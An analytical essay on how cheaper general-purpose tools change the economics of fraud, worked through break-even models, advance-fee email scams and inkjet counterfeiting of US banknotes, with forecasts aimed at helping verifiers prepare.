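# Forecasting which incidental capability gains will change the economics of fraud

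## How the cost of a fraud decides who commits it and how often

Fraud is taking money, goods or services by deception. Most frauds involve several steps. The offender needs a story or document, someone to present it to, a way past any checks, and a way to turn the result into money. Some frauds stay rare because one of these steps is slow, skilled or expensive. A counterfeiter has to make a convincing banknote before spending it, and a confidence trickster has to spend hours winning a stranger's trust. When a general-purpose tool makes such a step faster, easier or less expensive, new people may start committing the fraud, existing offenders may commit it more often, or little may change. Banks, insurers, employers and police would like to know in advance which to expect, because a new check can take months or years to put in place.

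An *incidental capability gain* is an improvement in a general tool, made for ordinary uses, that also makes a step in some crime easier. For example, once image generators could render legible text, which is useful for posters and menus, anyone could also use them to fake a restaurant receipt. Ekblom's *Future Imperfect*, a winter 2001–02 article on anticipating crime, describes a borough that introduced wheeled rubbish bins, which burglars were using within weeks to get over garden walls and store loot. "Incidental" describes the purpose of the improvement, not its size, so software that a thief writes to steal passwords does not count, however powerful it is. Incidental gains are awkward for forecasters because the people who build the tool have no reason to think about the crime, and by the time an offender notices the use, the tool is already in wide ordinary use.

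### When an attempt pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in the costs and benefits they face, not in their basic motives. Ehrlich (1996), in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, calculated an offender's expected net return as the expected payoff minus the direct cost of carrying out the offence, the legitimate wages given up, and the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction.

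Fraud suits a slightly different layout, because so much depends on whether the deception works. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let *v* be the gain after *cash-out*, the step that turns a successful deception into money the offender can spend. Let *c* be the *cost per attempt*, including the value of the offender's time, and *r* the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of what follows. An attempt pays when

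p × v > c + r

and the *break-even point* is where the two sides are equal.

A newcomer faces one more hurdle. The *entry cost*, E, is what a person must spend in money, time, skill or contacts before committing the fraud for the first time. Someone who expects to make n attempts gains by starting only if

n × (p × v − c − r) > E

An experienced offender has already paid E and can ignore it.

A fall in entry cost therefore changes who offends. Suppose, with invented figures, that learning to forge a document costs $500 in time and equipment, and that each attempt afterwards brings an average profit of $48. A forger recovers the $500 on the eleventh attempt. A full-time criminal reaches that point in a week or two, but a person with two or three chances a year would need roughly four or five years and probably never starts. If the $500 falls to nothing, the occasional offender profits from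 the first attempt. The full-time criminal has already spent the money, so he saves nothing and faces some new competition.

When each attempt costs less, offenders make more attempts. Ehrlich pointed out that good targets are limited and that offenders take the most rewarding first, so each further attempt tends to earn less. The offender stops when the next target's p × v no longer covers c + r, and cheaper attempts let the offender go further down the list before stopping. Suppose an offender in another country runs almost no risk of arrest. If each approach costs $2, the offender has no reason to target anyone whose expected yield is under $2. If it costs one cent, almost everyone is worth targeting. A fraud whose total cost hardly rises with the number of people targeted is a *scalable fraud*, and its profits depend on *victim density*, the share of the people targeted who would pay.

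Every fraud has a *limiting step*, the one whose cost or scarcity determines how much of the fraud takes place. Making a step cheaper changes little if it was already cheap. For example, if an attempt costs $42 and forgery accounts for $2 of that, free forgery lowers the total by less than 5 per cent.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. An employee considers adding one false $100 receipt to an expense claim, which has a 0.9 chance of going through. Forging the receipt takes an evening, which the employee values at $60. A later audit exposes one false claim in a hundred, paid or not, and leads to a dismissal that would cost the employee $4,000, so the expected penalty is $40. A claim refused at the first check causes only some embarrassment, which the sum leaves out. A professional forger can make the same receipt for $2, with the same chance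 of success and the same penalty.

| Situation | p × v | c | r | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, forging by hand | $90 | $60 | $40 | −$10 |
| Employee, with a tool that forges for $1 | $90 | $1 | $40 | $49 |
| Professional, before the tool | $90 | $2 | $40 | $48 |
| Professional, with the tool | $90 | $1 | $40 | $49 |
| Employee, with the tool, facing a stricter check | $40 | $1 | $40 | −$1 |

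The tool improves the employee's position by $59 and the professional's by $1. The $1 hardly matters to the professional, but the employee goes from a loss to a profit. Economists call such a person a *marginal offender*, someone close enough to the break-even point that a small fall in cost would lead them to offend. Whether the cost falls below the break-even point matters more than how far it falls. This employee breaks even at a forging cost of $50. A tool that cut the cost from $60 to $51 would produce no fraud, but one that cut it to $49 would be enough to tempt a person who cares only about money.

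The last row of the table shows the employer's response. The employer is the *verifier*, the person, firm or system that decides whether a claim, document or caller is genuine. It starts comparing receipts with card payments, and the chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.4. Forging a receipt still costs $1, but the fraud no longer pays. In Ehrlich's market model, potential victims respond to rising crime by spending more on protection, which raises offenders' costs and pulls the crime rate back down. A forecast that stops at the second row of the table will be too high whenever the verifier has an affordable response.

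Offenders probably do not weigh all four quantities alike, although the sum treats them that way. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence, and inferred that offenders have some taste for risk. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) gave a simpler explanation, that offenders attend to what is immediate and evident, including the risk that someone will stop them on the spot, and much less to eventual punishment. None of this evidence comes from document fraud, but it suggests that a change in p, the chance of getting past the check, will affect behaviour more than an equal change in r.

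### How many people stand near the line

A profitable fraud still leaves most people honest. Ehrlich handled this by giving each person a threshold, the minimum net return that would overcome their distaste for crime. Some people have a threshold near zero, many have one far above anything an expense claim could offer, and for practical purposes some have no price. When the return to a fraud rises, the newcomers are the people whose thresholds lie between the old return and the new one. If A is the number of people with access to the opportunity, and F(x) the share of them who would offend for a net return of x, then

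new offenders = A × [F(new return) − F(old return)]

Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 file expense claims, and the forging tool raises the return on a false claim from −$10 to $49. If ten of the 200 have thresholds in that range, the firm gets ten new offenders. The other 800 employees can use the tool at the same price, but they have no claim to attach a receipt to. In a second firm of the same size, where staff feel cheated over pay, sixty people might have thresholds in that range, which would make the forecast for the same tool six times as high.

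Ehrlich's version of the argument implies that total crime can respond to costs even if active offenders don't change how often they offend, because people at the margin enter and leave. It also implies that if the returns at which people would enter follow a bell-shaped distribution, the same fall in cost brings in few people when the return is far below most of these thresholds and many when it reaches the middle of the distribution. A series of small, harmless improvements in a tool is therefore poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

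The evidence on how many people fall in the middle is patchy. Felson and Clarke describe a 1920s American study that gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most behaved dishonestly some of the time. Clarke (2012) later conceded in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* that minor juvenile transgressions in artificial settings are very different from adult crime.

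In 1980 German authorities began to enforce a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, as a safety measure. A thief who took a motorcycle on impulse now stood out for riding without one. Recorded motorcycle thefts fell by nearly two thirds, from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Thieves who planned ahead could bring a helmet, so the size of the drop implies that a large share of the thefts had been committed by people whom a slight inconvenience could deter. The law made theft harder as a side effect, the reverse of an incidental capability gain that makes a crime easier.

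Fraud may not have as many marginal offenders. Clarke concludes that easy opportunities can draw generally law-abiding people into specific crimes if those people encounter them regularly, especially at work, though he adds that the evidence for his conclusions needs strengthening. Expense claims fit this description closely. In 1998 Felson and Clarke recommended preventing false claims by requiring original receipts and fixing daily allowances. Fixed allowances work however easy forgery becomes, but requiring original receipts protects the employer only as long as fake ones take some trouble to make.

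### Targets, guardians and the offender's resources

The break-even condition takes the chance of success and the number of people with access as given, but criminologists who study the circumstances of crime have tried to explain both. Under the routine activity approach, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, a predatory crime can occur only when a likely offender meets a suitable target in the absence of a capable guardian. Felson and Clarke explain that the guardian is seldom a police officer and can often be a neighbour, doorman or co-worker who happens to be present. In an expense fraud, the target is the money the firm pays out on proof of spending, and the guardian is the clerk responsible for checking that proof.

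Crime can therefore rise without any change in the number of offenders or in their motives, if targets multiply or guardians leave. Felson and Clarke use this to explain why burglaries of American and western European homes increased in the 1960s and 1970s. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set sold that year. Manufacturers had switched to transistors and plastics to please their customers, which filled houses with goods that burglars could carry. Homes also stood empty for longer as more women took full-time paid work, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of lighter televisions. It still illustrates how a product improvement unrelated to crime can raise crime rates.

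The rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with Derek Cornish in the 1980s, holds that offenders act for a purpose, but with little time and poor information, and consider only a few costs and benefits at once. Felson and Clarke therefore recommend analysing very specific kinds of offence. A joyrider, a thief who wants spare parts and a thief who wants a lift home all steal cars, but each looks for a different car. By the same reasoning, "fraud" is far too broad a category for a forecast, because a tool that helps someone pad an expense claim may be useless to someone who wants to empty a stranger's bank account.

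For a long time, researchers in this school wrote more about situations than about what offenders bring to them. In *Going equipped*, Ekblom and Tilley (2000) argued that offenders can exploit an opportunity only if they have the resources to do so. An open third-floor window, for example, is an opportunity for someone with a ladder. They also argued that researchers should study how such resources develop, spread and change. Ekblom later listed these resources as tools, software, weapons, knowledge, skills and access to criminal networks, and argued that they were key to what makes a crime opportunity but had been neglected.

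Ekblom's best example is a spanner. Public buildings had protected their fittings with unusually shaped bolts that ordinary spanners could not grip. Then mail-order catalogues began to advertise the "Gator Grip", a universal socket spanner that fitted almost anything, and thieves could dismantle the fittings again. The buildings, the bolts and the thieves' motives had not changed, but one resource had become cheap, and this method of protection stopped working. He gives no count of thefts before and after, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not show how large the effect was.

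In the break-even condition, entry cost is the price of the resources a person lacks. An incidental capability gain lowers the price of one of them and usually doesn't affect the others. The universal spanner, for example, did not help a thief find a buyer for brass fittings. The same example explains why trends are a poor guide in this field. Ekblom regards projections of crime from the economic cycle or the number of teenagers as useful for general statements such as "expect more property crime". But a new resource in the hands of ingenious people breaks the trend, and past figures do not reflect it.

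### How a new crime grows and where it stops

A *crime harvest* is the burst of offending that follows an innovation whose criminal uses were ignored. *Criminology and the crystal ball* (Grundy, Rogerson and Pease, winter 1998–99) divides the process into three phases: an innovation is introduced without regard for its effects on crime, offenders take advantage of it (the harvest), and a remedy is fitted afterwards. In its example, designers of plastic window frames put the beading that holds the glass on the outside, burglars learned to exploit this, and manufacturers redesigned the frames.

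Grundy and colleagues say that the three phases invariably occur, for every innovation from coinage to mobile phones. The sequence fairly describes the harvests that happened, but the claim that it always happens is too strong. People remember the innovations that criminals took up and have no reason to record the far larger number that they left alone. A forecaster needs to know what proportion of innovations lead to a harvest, and cannot work that out from a list of harvests. A harvest can also end without a remedy, as it did for the pocket calculator, which nobody needed to fit with a lock. Felson and Clarke observe that thefts of a new product climb while it is becoming popular and fall once nearly everyone who wants one has it.

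*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of how computer-dependent crimes grow. It treats a cybercrime as a business start-up and describes its development in six stages. The first is an enabler, the infrastructure the crime needs to begin. The second is a barrier to entry, which keeps most would-be offenders out. Those who get past it need pathways to scale, which are ways to reach more victims without a matching rise in effort. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of people willing to move stolen money, then slow growth. The business can continue while defenders are absent or ineffective. The last stage is saturation, when offenders run short of victims or undermine one another's business.

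A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog that members of the team write for, notes that a criminal gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to grow out of its own profits. This makes entry costs more important in crime than in ordinary commerce. A legitimate founder with a good idea can borrow money to cover them, whereas a gang without savings has to wait until they fall. A drop in the price of a general tool may therefore help such a gang get started in much the way outside investment would.

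The six stages overlap considerably with the break-even condition. Barriers are entry costs, a severe bottleneck is a limiting step, and weak defenders mean a high chance of success and a low expected penalty. The stages also add an order of events, which helps distinguish two forecasts that look alike at the start. If a tool removes the barrier to a fraud that has no serious bottleneck, the fraud can grow until it reaches saturation. If a bottleneck remains, many people will try the fraud and few will make money. The evidence for the stages consists of case studies and the researchers' long experience. The researchers say the stages may help predict which new cybercrimes will succeed, and they are right to be cautious, since explaining known successes is easier than predicting new ones.

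### Substitution or expansion

Criminologists disagreed for decades about whether opportunity causes crime, a question that bears directly on these forecasts. Clarke came to believe that it does, and that closing an opportunity therefore lowers the total amount of crime. He recalls that his critics in the 1970s thought opportunity affected only when and where determined people committed crimes they would have committed anyway. On their view, closing one opportunity only produces *displacement*, in which offenders move to another target or type of fraud because the first has become harder.

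The same disagreement arises when an opportunity opens. On the critics' view, a cheap new tool should lead to *substitution*, in which existing offenders change their method while the amount of fraud stays about the same. On Clarke's view, it should lead to *expansion*, a rise in the number of offenders or attempts. Felson and Clarke argue for expansion with the example of a store that makes shoplifting easy. Such a store causes more shoplifting because more people take part and each thief becomes more efficient. A lower entry cost has the first effect, and a lower cost per attempt has the second.

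Most of the evidence comes from cases where someone removed an opportunity for fraud. For example, the cloning of American mobile phones cost as much as $800 million in one year and ended without a shift to the next most common phone fraud. Felson and Clarke infer that if removing an opportunity reduces crime, providing one must increase it. This is reasonable but does not always hold, because removing any essential step stops a fraud, while making one step cheap spreads it only if the remaining steps are cheap too. Expansion therefore has to be shown case by case, and five questions help identify what matters in each.

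1. Which cost fell? It may be the entry cost, the cost per attempt, or neither, if the tool chiefly raised the chance of success by producing better work.

2. For whom did it fall? A saving that transforms the position of an amateur may be worth a dollar to a professional, and it counts for nothing among people who have no access to the opportunity.

3. What stayed costly? Finding victims, getting past the verifier and cashing out all have their own price, and any of them can be the limiting step.

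4. How did the verifier respond? The answer includes the delay, because offenders profit in the interval, and the cost that the new check puts on honest customers.

5. Was the result substitution or expansion? A rise in recorded losses cannot settle this by itself, since one gang with a better method and a thousand first-time amateurs can produce the same total. Better evidence would be a count of distinct offenders, or a fall in the older method to match the rise in the new one.

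## Advance-fee letters after email made sending almost free

In an advance-fee fraud, the offender promises the victim a large sum and asks for a smaller payment first, to release it. The fraud is much older than email. In the version called the Spanish prisoner, a stranger writes from a foreign jail, asks for help in recovering a fortune and offers a share of it. The website Priceonomics quotes an 1898 New York Times article on the trick, headlined "An Old Swindle Revived". The story has changed little since then, but sending it to a stranger now costs far less.

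### From handwriting to internet cafés

The early letters took a lot of work. The Appendix's *Proto-Spam* (2013), an article on police files in the British National Archives, describes a series that a supposed prisoner named Luis Ramos sent to a London shopkeeper in 1905. The shopkeeper received several handwritten letters, then a note from a "chaplain" in a different hand, a will, a death certificate and a newspaper notice of the prisoner's death. The request for £59 came only at the end, and the shopkeeper took the bundle to the police. A Scottish woman who received similar letters sent a cheque for £60. Ramos also spent effort on people who could never pay, including a man who had died more than twenty years earlier.

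In the 1930s and 1940s, a sender in Mexico City used a typewriter and took names from *Who's Who*, a directory of prominent people. He sent more letters than Ramos had, but he wrote them hurriedly and seldom enclosed documents. Easier writing and a ready list of targets had led fraudsters to send more letters well before computers were available.

The Nigerian version developed through paper letters in the 1980s. Brunton, in *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam*, dates its popularity to the collapse of the country's oil boom. It became known as "419", after the section of the Nigerian criminal code that covers fraud. Postage was expensive enough that the senders forged it. According to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's 1998 announcement, *Postal Inspectors Crackdown on Nigerian Scam*, inspectors at New York's JFK airport destroyed more than two million letters with counterfeit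 Nigerian stamps in a few months. Complaints about the letters fell by 80 per cent, though that figure counts people who received a letter, not people who lost money. Some senders responded by posting their letters from neighbouring countries.

Email needed no stamps and bypassed the sorting office, where inspectors could stop the letters. Legitimate American advertisers paid at least $250,000 to mail a million letters, while spammers for hire charged about $80 to send a million emails. Offenders who had been forging their postage saved less than this difference by switching to email. Still, Brunton reports that the young men who wrote the emails paid 70 cents an hour in an internet café, or $2 for a whole night, so almost anyone could afford to start.

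The rest of the fraud took as much work as before. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that the scam begins as a mass mailing and then turns into one-to-one manipulation. In Brunton's account, junior writers passed anyone who replied up to a smaller group of bosses, who could supply forged stationery and stage meetings abroad. Collecting the money was easier than it is for a thief with stolen bank passwords, because the victims sent it themselves. Once sending was almost free, the limiting step became the time scammers spent answering people who would never pay.

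### The scammer's false positives

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats the scammer's choice of whom to answer as a classification problem, like a doctor's decision about whom to operate on. A person is *viable* if they would end up paying. Since the first email costs almost nothing, the model counts a person as attacked only when the scammer starts to correspond with them. A true positive is a viable person whom the scammer answers, and a false positive is someone who takes up the scammer's time and then backs out.

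Let N be the number of people and d the victim density, the share of them who are viable. Let G be the net gain from a viable person and C the cost of a wasted correspondence. If the scammer answers a share t of the viable people and a share f of the others, then

profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

A scammer who answers everybody has t = f = 1 and makes money only if d > C / (G + C). If one person in a hundred is viable, each victim must bring in more than 99 times what a wasted correspondence costs.

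Scammers can do better by being selective, because some people look more promising than others. Suppose the scammer ranks everyone and works down the list. The people near the top include many victims for each time-waster, and the mix gets steadily worse. The scammer should stop when the next victim would cost as much in wasted correspondence as that victim would bring in. At that point the increase in t for a small increase in f equals

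(1 − d) / d × C / G

If density falls tenfold, this figure rises at least tenfold, so the scammer has to stop much nearer the top of the list. There are a tenth as many victims, and he can profitably look for only a fraction of them.

The table applies this to 10,000 people. Each victim pays $200 and each correspondence costs the scammer $20, so G is $180. These dollar amounts are invented, but the shares answered come from Herley's illustration, in which the scammer can tell viable people from non-viable ones 90 per cent of the time.

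| | 1 person in 10 would pay | 1 person in 100 would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Viable people answered | 818 | 34 |
| Other people answered | 1,638 | 129 |
| Gain from victims | $147,240 | $6,120 |
| Cost of wasted correspondence | $32,760 | $2,580 |
| Profit | $114,480 | $3,540 |

When the density of viable people falls tenfold, the number of victims falls 24-fold and profit falls 32-fold. The scammer on the right can't make up the difference by answering more people. Answering all 10,000 would lose $180,000, and being only as selective as the scammer on the left would lose about $21,000. The size of the drop depends on how well the scammer can pick out viable people and on how rare they already are. In one of Herley's cases, a fall from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

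Scammers with small budgets also risk going broke through bad luck. If each correspondence costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, a scammer who starts with $10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before finding a victim, even if the payoff is large enough to make the scam profitable on average. Herley concluded that scammers with small budgets have to be even more selective than the formula suggests.

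### Why an absurd opening may help

On a website that collects scam emails, 51 per cent of the messages mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries. By then Nigeria was widely associated with fraud, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would have had good reason to name another country. Herley argues that the scammer wants few replies from people who won't pay. Anyone who recognises the story, looks it up or asks a relative drops out before the scammer has to do any work, and those who write back are unusually likely to pay. In Herley's view, a more plausible email would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

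Herley's explanation is ingenious but has a serious gap. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counted the emails scammers sent without knowing which ones earned money. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails and hardly ever succeed, while a few better-disguised messages make most of the profit. The article also offers simpler reasons for the Nigerian setting. Scammers copy relatives and friends who have done well, and people in Nigeria can supply local documents and accomplices more easily there than in Romania.

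Brunton's account fits the copying explanation, since the café writers worked from templates they shared by email and on memory sticks. The paper letters of the 1990s also told a Nigerian story, at a time when fewer people would have recognised it. The setting, at least, therefore did not begin as a way to screen email replies, though it may still have worked as one. Herley's arithmetic about labour holds whether scammers chose the wording to screen replies or inherited it, so a forecaster does not need to know which they did.

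### Mass attacks and targeted ones

The advance-fee email combines two kinds of attack with very different economics. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) contrasts scalable attacks with targeted ones, in which effort grows in proportion to the number of people attacked.

The figures for mass attacks came from a measurement of real spam. In 2008 a team of computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email. They altered some of the outgoing messages so that the links led to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no payment. Over 26 days Storm tried to send these messages to almost 348 million addresses. Mail servers accepted about 83 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy, or about one attempted purchase for every 12 million addresses. Their orders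 would have totaled $2,731.88.

The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5 per cent of Storm's activity and that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in around $7,000 a day. At the going rate, sending the messages in the sample would have cost more than $25,000, roughly nine times what they earned. The campaign therefore made sense only if Storm's owners were sending the spam for themselves. The response rate for one campaign selling pills is a poor guide to how many people would answer a plea from a deposed minister's widow, but it does show that a tiny response can keep a mass mailing going.

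A fraudster working by hand could not live on such a response rate. Herley calculated that if the campaign just broke even on $2,800, someone who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each target could reach only 386 people for the same money. To match the spammer's revenue at about $100 a sale, that person would have to sell to one target in 14. They could instead pick people who are visibly much richer than average, but fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth. The largest advance-fee loss Brunton describes involved a target of this kind. Between 1995 and 1997 the banker Nelson Sakaguchi transferred $242 million from a Brazilian bank to fraudsters who had promised him a share in an airport project.

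Herley cited an experiment in which generic phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords, fooled 16 per cent of recipients, while personalised ones fooled 72 per cent. But each message in the pharmacy campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent. Herley found that even if personalising raised the yield 4.5 times, as in the experiment, it would have to add less than $0.00002 per message to be worthwhile, which rules out any human effort. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* puts the cost of machine personalisation at about $0.03 an email, which is some 1,500 times too expensive for that campaign but could easily be profitable in a fraud where each victim is worth thousands of dollars.

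*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses the same reasoning to explain why so many feasible attacks never happen. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield. A criminal whose attacks must be profitable on average therefore doesn't try.

### What stopped the growth

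Mass mailings are easy to notice, which helps both the people who block them and the rivals who copy them. By 2008 the large email providers were blocking nearly all of Storm's messages. In the team's test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Senders could make up for the filters only by sending more, which provided more examples for training the filters.

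The public also learned to recognise the scam. In May 2011 Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria" into its search box. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on a 2010 talk by Herley, describes how users had built up some immunity after nearly twenty years of mass attacks, and how attackers' returns were falling. Each person who learns to recognise the story lowers victim density, and in Herley's model profits fall faster than density does.

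Competition lowered returns further. Herley compared offenders to farmers who overgraze a common field, since each puts in more effort while the return from every inbox falls. The six-stage model of cybercrime ends with this saturation. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised earned about $200 million a year in revenue worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Their estimate covers all spam, most of which is unrelated to advance fees.

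The evidence of a plateau in advance-fee fraud itself is indirect. Brunton explains that few victims come forward, out of shame and because many believed they were helping to smuggle stolen money. This also makes it hard to tell how much email fraud replaced paper letters and how much was new. Some offenders moved from paper to email. The café writers look more like newcomers who could start because the entry cost was low, but nobody has counted them. Paper letters also survived. In 2019 a reader of the online-crime blog Krebs on Security (2019) received an $11.6 million version by post.

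### What cheaper replies should do

Herley's model predicts the effect of any later tool, such as a chatbot, that makes the correspondence cheaper. If the cost of each correspondence falls from $20 to $2, the scammer in the right-hand column of the table should answer 82 of the 100 viable people instead of 34, and about 1,800 of the others instead of 129. His profit rises from $3,540 to about $12,600. Victims more than double, but the number of people who waste his time rises fourteenfold, so the public should notice many more scam conversations before losses rise nearly as much.

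Smaller sums should become worth pursuing, because scammers will spend less labour for each victim who pays. Hobbyists who waste scammers' time by keeping them talking should do less damage. Opening letters should become more believable, because screening out sceptics will save less labour. If the letters stay as outlandish as before, that would support the view that scammers had been copying one another.

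The gains should also shrink as more offenders adopt the tool and compete for the same victims. If replies become easy to produce but the number of victims hardly changes, the main limit was most likely the supply of people willing to believe the story or the difficulty of collecting their money.

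## Counterfeit banknotes and cheques after scanners and home printers

Manufacturers designed scanners, colour copiers, laser and inkjet printers and desktop publishing software for reports, brochures and family photographs. These tools also made it cheap to produce a convincing document, and in the late 1980s and 1990s they began to help with two old crimes, counterfeiting banknotes and forging cheques. Because both crimes used the same tools, most of the difference in how they developed must come from other parts of each crime, such as how the offender turns the paper into money and who checks it.

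Counterfeiting dollars used to require a press, special supplies and training. In 1992 about 90 per cent of counterfeit notes still came off lithographic presses, according to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). Counterfeiters had to print large batches to recover the cost of a press, and these usually left a trail that the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, could follow back to the source. The high entry cost therefore kept amateurs out and made professionals easier to catch.

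The equipment then became cheap. In 1985 the only colour copiers available cost more than $40,000. By 1993 anyone with a personal computer could add a scanner for a few hundred dollars and a basic colour printer for $1,000 or less. In the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006), officials put the cost of everything a digital counterfeiter needed at under $300.

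### Forecasts from 1982 onwards

American officials foresaw the problem more than a decade before it arrived. In 1982 the Battelle laboratories studied when the threat would arrive for the US Federal Reserve, and in July the Treasury set up a programme to monitor ways of deterring counterfeiters. In 1985 a National Research Council committee warned that good colour copiers and scanner-printer combinations would spread within five years and create a new group of "crime-of-opportunity" counterfeiters. It urged the government to start redesigning the currency at once, and a second committee repeated the advice in 1987.

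Office copiers produced only about $1 million in false notes in 1990, but $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992. Inkjet notes were almost unknown until October 1992, but over the next nine months the Secret Service recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases, involving 2,283 notes with a face value of just over $66,000. The $20 note was the most common, and in 41 of the 115 cases involving it, the offender had passed only one or two.

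The 1993 committee concluded that these casual offenders were a greater threat than professionals, because they would be numerous, scattered and almost impossible to trace. To judge how many people might be tempted, it looked at a national survey on home taping, which found that 40 per cent of Americans over the age of ten had taped music in the past year. The committee admitted that the comparison was far from perfect, since most people taped for their own use. Home taping also didn't require deceiving a shopkeeper, as spending a fake note does. In 2005, when most American households probably had a computer, the Secret Service made 3,345 arrests related to inkjet counterfeiting.

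### Who printed the false notes

The committees were right about the change in method, and the Treasury's figures for the United States show how fast it happened. A "plant" is any place where someone prints counterfeits, including a bedroom.

| Fiscal year | Inkjet notes passed | Share of value of all false notes passed | Inkjet plants closed | Inkjet-related arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $0.2 million | 0.5% | 29 of 153 | 37 of 1,856 |
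| 1997 | $6.1 million | 19% | 321 of 435 | 1,100 of 2,436 |
| 1998 | $17.1 million | 43% | 547 of 616 | 2,618 of 3,569 |
| 2001 | $18.4 million | 39% | 608 of 651 | 4,536 of 5,241 |
| 2005 | $29.2 million | 52% | 598 of 611 | 3,345 of 3,717 |

The Treasury labels the notes in this series "digital", but the 2005 value matches the Secret Service's separate figure for inkjet notes, so the series probably leaves out notes made on colour copiers and laser printers. Adding them raises the 2005 share to about 56 per cent.

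The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) divides counterfeiters into five classes. *Primitive* counterfeiters alter genuine notes by hand. *Opportunists* use home or office equipment obtained for legitimate purposes, print a few notes at a time and spend them personally or through friends. *Petty criminals* use similar equipment but counterfeit repeatedly and deliberately. *Professional criminals* have printing skills and a distribution network. *State-sponsored* counterfeiters reproduce the government's own processes, and American officials attribute the "supernotes" made this way to North Korea. The Secret Service's figures for 2005 give each class's share of the false notes passed in the United States.

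| Class | Main method | Value passed, fiscal 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Altering real notes | Too little to register |
| Opportunist and petty criminal | Inkjet printers, copiers, laser printers | $31.3 million |
| Professional criminal | Offset presses, mostly abroad | $23.5 million |
| State-sponsored | Engraved plates | $1.4 million |

The committee put the typical opportunist's age at "perhaps 18". The Treasury found juveniles in only about 600 of some 3,000 counterfeiting plants closed over five years, and concluded that this was not mainly a juvenile crime. Both can be right if older petty criminals ran many of the plants, but the Secret Service's figures don't show whether they did.

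### Why the total stayed small

These newcomers were the marginal offenders that the break-even condition predicts, and there were thousands of them. The amount of false money grew, but it changed much less than the method did. Dividing the value of inkjet notes by their share of the total implies that roughly $35 million in false notes was passed in the United States in 1995. The total was $56.2 million in 2005, and *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) estimates it at $102 million in 2023. Between 1995 and 2023, the value of genuine dollars in circulation worldwide rose from about $400 billion to $2.3 trillion. Americans accepted about $1 in false notes for every $11,500 of genuine currency in circulation worldwide in 1995, every $13,500 in 2005 and every $22,500 in 2023.

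Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, also estimated how many false notes are in circulation. The most likely figure is about one in 80,000, compared with one in 10,000 in the Treasury's 2006 estimate. Part of that drop comes from the method, because investigators are now more confident that a false note stays in circulation for only a month or so. The yearly ratios are safer to compare, although they also make recent counterfeiting look less common, because people at home and abroad have been holding more cash, which adds to the currency total without creating chances to pass fakes.

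Passing the notes was the limiting step. A printer makes a $20 note cheaper to produce but no easier to spend, and each note brings in at most $20 of goods or change. The offender has to pass notes in person, over and over, in places that have not already been fooled. Judson reports that false notes rarely survive more than a couple of transactions. In 2023 nearly 90 per cent of the false notes worth $20 or less were of low quality, so a cashier who looked would usually have noticed. The Secret Service also reports convicting more than 90 per cent of counterfeiters, though that figure can't include those it never finds.

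### New notes, machine checks and limits built into copiers

The government responded mainly by redesigning the notes. It added some security features from 1990, and in 1996 the Treasury issued a new $100 note, the first significant redesign in nearly seventy years and eleven years after the Council's advice to start at once. Coloured versions of the $20, $50 and $10 notes followed between 2003 and 2006, with features such as watermarks, embedded threads and colour-changing ink, which are hard to reproduce with a flat image. In experiments cited by the National Research Council, people found inkjet fakes easier to spot than offset ones, and fakes of the new notes easier to spot than fakes of the old.

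Machines took over some of the checking. Fifteen years before the 2007 study, hardly any machines could read banknotes. By the time of the study, machines in vending, shops and banks were processing more than $64 billion in notes a year. Federal Reserve Banks examine the notes that commercial banks deposit and send suspect ones to the Secret Service.

Central banks also tried to stop the copying itself. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, formed a study group on colour copiers and scanners. In May 2000 their governors authorised a system to deter counterfeiting by computer. The Bank for International Settlements (2004) announced technology that prevents computers and digital imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note. Several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily. Currency News reports that the agreement behind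 it now runs to the end of 2029.

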